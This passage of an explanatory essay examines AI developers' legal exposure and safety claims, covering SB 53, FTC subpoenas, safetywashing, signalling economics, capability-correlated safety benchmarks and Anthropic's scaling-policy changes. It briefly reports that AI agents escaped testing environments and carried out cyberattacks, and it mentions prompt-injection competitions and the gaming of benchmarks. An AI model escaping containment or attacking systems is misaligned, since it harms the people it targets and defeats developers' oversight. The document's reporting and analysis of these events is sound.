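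Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer could break the rule on false statements without facing this fine. Even the maximum is small for a large developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it far more.

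In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

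The accusation came from an outside group, not the state, but it shows how the law could affect what companies write. Before SB 53, an ambiguous sentence in a framework was mainly a problem for readers. Now it could help or hurt the developer's case in court. The law allows developers to respond by writing either clearer commitments or weaker ones. It requires a framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't set how strict it has to be, and a developer that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

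### The actions of autumn 2026

During 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their systems acted without authorisation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the two companies and others over the risks their technology might pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer.

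On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards in demands of more than 50 pages each. According to one person familiar with the matter, the FTC also wanted marketing materials and planned to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concern possible violations of consumer protection law, but the agency declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

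The reported request for marketing materials is important because it would let the FTC compare what a company told buyers with what its staff knew at the time, which no customer could do from public documents. If testers had reported a serious failure a week before the company advertised a safeguard as reliable, the dates could matter more than any technical argument about the test. But an investigation isn't an accusation, and the FTC may find the claims were accurate.

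Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

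Both actions mainly concern consumers, and a ruling that ChatGPT misled parents might not address the software a bank buys. The cases still matter to businesses because the states are relying on consumer protection laws, and Texas used a law of that kind against Pieces, which sold to hospitals. Businesses and consumers also often use the same underlying models, so documents from these cases could show what OpenAI knew about a failure that affects both.

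Third, liability limits and arbitration clauses bind only the parties to a contract. A customer who has agreed to recover no more than a year's fees can't easily escape that limit, but it doesn't bind the FTC or the states. For a seller with strict standard terms, a government lawsuit may be the main legal reason to keep its sales claims accurate.

### More accurate, or more silent?

Developers can respond to legal risk by checking their claims or by making fewer of them. Research on securities lawsuits suggests that many companies make fewer. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions over companies' disclosures. They found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued, and found no evidence that their disclosures improved.

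*Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (2005), by Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu, is more encouraging. It found no evidence that disclosing bad news early brought on lawsuits, and some evidence that it prevented certain kinds. The two findings are compatible, because early disclosure may help a company avoid a lawsuit, while a company that has already been sued may become afraid to speak. Both studies are about financial information, mainly earnings forecasts, which investors can soon compare with the real figures. Customers seldom have anything to compare an AI company's failure rate with, so they are less likely to notice when the company stays silent about it.

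The effect should also depend on which law the company is concerned about. Advertising law mostly punishes statements, so a company that never mentions a failure rate usually doesn't have to substantiate one, although leaving out a fact can still be deceptive if it makes an advertisement misleading. Under section 11, by contrast, an important omission can create as much liability as a false statement. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, so they can't stay silent about it.

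If developers follow these incentives, they will publish more about catastrophic risk and become vaguer about everyday reliability. That would be bad for business customers, who could read a careful account of whether a model could help build a weapon, but not how often it makes an accounting error. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep publishing reliability results, especially good ones, but none of the rules described here requires this.

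Customers can partly correct this through their own contracts. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the signed order form overrides the standard terms when the two conflict. A buyer with enough bargaining power could therefore use the form to specify the task, an error rate, how both sides will count errors, and what OpenAI owes if it misses the target. OpenAI might refuse for good reasons, such as not knowing how the customer's staff will use the product. But if a seller advertises a figure and won't put a version of it in the contract, the buyer should ask why and plan for the possibility that the true figure is considerably worse.

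## Does competition on safety make AI products safer?

Advertising law and contracts give AI developers reasons to avoid false claims, but few reasons to make a product safer than its customers demand. Anthropic argues that competition can provide those reasons, because a company that takes safety seriously and succeeds should put pressure on its rivals to match it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Critics expect companies to compete mainly on looking safe, since that costs less. The evidence so far suggests that competition improves the aspects of safety that customers can check and would pay for, but does much less to reduce harm to everyone else.

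### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several ways competition on safety could make AI products safer. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract talented staff, so companies that want the same people have to match those practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

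He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about.

The safety framework is a better documented example. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) also takes some credit for other companies' filters against bioweapons requests, and for laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish frameworks.

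Competition with Anthropic can't explain all of this. The evaluation group METR had introduced the idea of such a policy, as Anthropic acknowledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, and that promise may have influenced some of the later frameworks more than Anthropic's example did. A company can also publish a similar document without adopting the same safeguards. SaferAI's researchers scored 12 frameworks, and the median score was only 18%.

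Rivals have matched each other more convincingly on things customers can see. Anthropic promised to defend customers against copyright claims after several competitors had done so, and Anthropic and OpenAI both redesigned their monitoring when businesses objected to having their data stored. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a forum post, explains that this happens because customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company fixes the fault, its rivals have to fix it too. The post warns against relying on the same pressure for safety in general.

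Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off, arguing that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are still "woefully inadequate".

### Safetywashing

In 2023 another forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, compared safetywashing, or looking safer than one is, to greenwashing. The word "greenwashing" goes back to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved money on laundry.

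An AI company could choose whichever kind of safety work is most convenient, or use "safety" to mean only that its model avoids bias and hateful language. It could also publicise its safety team while giving the team little power. According to the post, some of this may be better than nothing. Its most important objection is that a company that wins customers' approval with the safety label alone has less reason to do the safety work.

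Outsiders can test whether a product fails, but they can only infer a company's priorities from what it gives up. A profit motive alone doesn't prove that a company is misleading people, because a company can publish an accurate test result purely to increase sales.

Under either account, we should expect companies to talk about safety and imitate each other. The accounts differ on expensive practices. If the race to the top works, rivals should copy these too, and the leader should keep its practices when they become expensive. If companies are mostly safetywashing, cheap practices should spread, but companies should drop expensive ones shortly before they would hurt the business.

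### When buyers can't see quality

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why honest sellers can fail in a market where buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument applies to AI products too.

Suppose a careful product is worth 50 to a buyer and costs 40 to make, while a careless one is worth 20 and costs 10. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and expect equal numbers of each, will pay at most the average value, 35. Careful sellers would lose at least 5 on every sale, so they leave, and buyers who realise this will pay at most 20. This can happen even if no seller lies. Some buyers would have paid 45 for a careful product, which would have left both sides better off, but they can't find one they trust.

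In 1973 Michael Spence, another economist, showed how a signal can solve this problem. Suppose a safety label costs c and lets its holder charge 50. A careful seller with the label earns 50 − 40 − c, so the label is worth having only if c is at most 10. A careless seller earns 50 − 10 − c with the label and 20 − 10 without it, so it will get the label too unless c is at least 30.

The label separates careful sellers from careless ones only if it costs careful sellers at most 10 and careless ones at least 30. Raising the cost for everyone doesn't help, because a label that costs everyone 20 is too expensive for careful sellers and still profitable for careless ones.

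A slogan such as "safety first" costs either kind of seller almost nothing. Careless sellers would gain nearly 30 by using it if buyers believed it, so buyers learn to ignore it. The law can penalise false slogans, but the penalty must be higher to make up for the companies that aren't caught. If regulators catch one false claim in ten, the penalty must be 300, six times the price of the product, to impose an average cost of 30.

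Published tests can work better because passing can cost a careless seller more than a careful one. Running the test might cost any seller 5. If a careless seller could pass only by making its product as safe as its rival's, it would have to spend another 30, which is too much to make passing worthwhile. But if it could pass for 12 by picking an easy test or training its model on similar questions, it would earn 28 instead of 10, and buyers would learn nothing from the result.

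Access for outside evaluators is harder to fake. Careful and careless companies both have to provide desks and staff time, but only the careless ones have serious failures for the evaluators to find. Access works as a signal only if the evaluators can publish their findings and the company can't replace them with more lenient ones. The fixed cost can also deter small careful companies. If it came to 12 per sale, such a company would lose money by offering access, and buyers might wrongly conclude from the lack of access that it was careless.

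All these calculations assume that the careful product is worth 30 more to the buyer. That is plausible for a safeguard against data leaks. A safeguard that stops strangers from building a biological weapon may be worth nothing extra to a law firm, and it may make the product worse for a drug company. Those customers wouldn't pay for it even if it came with a perfectly reliable label. Developers would then need another reason to bear the cost, such as a law, an agreement with their rivals or their own conscience.

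### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can sometimes pass a safety test just by building a more capable model. Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, combining its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

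The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including scores on well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safety achievement without having done any safety work. Some benchmarks showed a different pattern. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers recommended that safety research concentrate on measures that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

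Customers still benefit if a more capable model makes fewer false statements. The study only undermines the claim that the improvement shows special care. It also covered models that developers have long since replaced.

Newer results show that some kinds of safety don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, people made 1.8 million attempts to mislead 22 AI agents. A model's size and capability did little to predict how well it resisted. In Anthropic's September 2026 browser test without safeguards, attackers also succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against the cheaper Sonnet 5. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3, then its strongest reasoning model, hallucinated on 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1.

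A good score on prompt injection is therefore better evidence of safety work than a good score on truthfulness was in 2024. That could change if developers start training their models on the benchmarks, so buyers have more reason to trust tests that a third party keeps secret or regularly updates.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy covers catastrophic risk, the kind of safety customers have the least reason to pay for, and it included a promise that would be expensive to keep. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, described the original policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until that protection was ready.

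In a footnote, Anthropic limited the promise. It "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version had allowed lowering safeguards only in an "extreme emergency".

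On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, and it promises to delay only in certain circumstances.

| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | Main limit |
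|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A model in training needs protection that isn't ready | Anthropic may lower its standards if a rival passes the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained | The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
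| February 2026 | All competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own measures are weaker | One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay if it is in a close race with at least one careless rival.

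Anthropic mainly argues that it can't solve the problem by pausing alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also admitted that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Some of the protections it might have needed were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

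Williams and Freund add another argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy. He argues that because crossing a threshold could force an expensive pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed one.

Commercial pressure may have played a part too. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That agrees with the official reason, but a company giving in to competition would describe its decision the same way.

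Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic has a partial defence, since careful readers could learn from the footnote that the promise had limits. But Williams and Freund point out that many people thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, concedes that this impression was easy to get. A customer who relies on the headline and misses the condition in a footnote is in much the same position as one who reads only a sales page.

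Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but later saw it more favourably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow, and they value the new Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic went ahead with a model. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything similar. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 statement by Anthropic's critics, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is fair, but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long post that listed what had gone wrong.

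In an earlier change that attracted less attention, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stricter security standard had to stop. It did this in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be correct, but a company's claim to meet a standard is less convincing when it loosened the standard just before applying it.

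The revision supports the safetywashing account on one important point. Rivals copied the policy's framework, but Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before ever having to keep it. A promise about the future requires nothing of a company on the day it is made. It works as a signal only if breaking it would seriously hurt the company, and Anthropic could change this one with the approval of its own board.

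Some evidence also supports the race-to-the-top account. Anthropic didn't remove any existing safeguards, and it credits the old policy with pushing it to build them. It has also met some of the non-binding goals that replaced the promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule, though Anthropic judged the result itself. The policy also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. Such a promise encourages companies to copy only affordable improvements.

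### A pause without a promise

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It would use the time to make the model harder to steal and more likely to follow human intentions. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

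Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the delay and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also held back new models for general customers until its misuse filters improved. Amodei presented both decisions as the company's own choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had made clear since April that the company could pause even where it had not promised to, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

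The written promise was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Critics who thought the company would never slow down after dropping it were wrong, at least about a short delay. But a voluntary pause gives rivals and customers less assurance than a promise would, because they can't know in advance when Anthropic will pause.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the company's initial valuation, 11 days earlier, as $1.5 trillion, and a 7% rise on that would be about $105 billion. Investors may have thought that delaying the model would protect the company's reputation, or that a model worth delaying must be very powerful, but they may also have been reacting to something else. If the delay did make Anthropic more valuable, it isn't much of a sacrifice, although the company could still lose sales if it lasts.

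Competitors' responses will be the more important evidence about the race to the top. If other developers delay models that fall short of similar standards, Anthropic's example will have influenced an expensive decision. If they use the six weeks to win Anthropic's customers, that will support the argument it gave in February for dropping the promise.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings are part of its marketing. A company that says its model could be used to attack a power grid is also saying the model is very good at writing code. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as a strategy to strengthen its market position through a safety narrative. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley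 University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

The suspicion goes back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision brought the company a lot of publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

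A company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, and the warning can be true whatever the motive. Amodei published research on AI risks in 2016, years before he had a product to sell, so he can't have invented the concern to promote Claude. But that history doesn't explain why Anthropic repeats a particular warning when it does.

The content of a warning is better evidence. Warnings about what a model can do also make it sound valuable, while warnings that it may not obey, or that its maker may become unable to measure whether it will, make it sound like a bad purchase. Anthropic has given both kinds, and the second kind appears in its share prospectus. Legal caution could explain some of those, but a marketing department is unlikely to have chosen them.

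Safety warnings can also harm the company that issues them, because governments may believe its products are dangerous and restrict them. On June 4, Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that, the following week, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unexplained national security concerns. The order may have had nothing to do with the report.

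The rules a company asks for are another test. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing that June. Such a rule could suit a large developer that already runs the tests, since it would raise costs for smaller competitors. In November, he suggested that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This proposal is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would probably slow the leading companies most, including Anthropic. For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.
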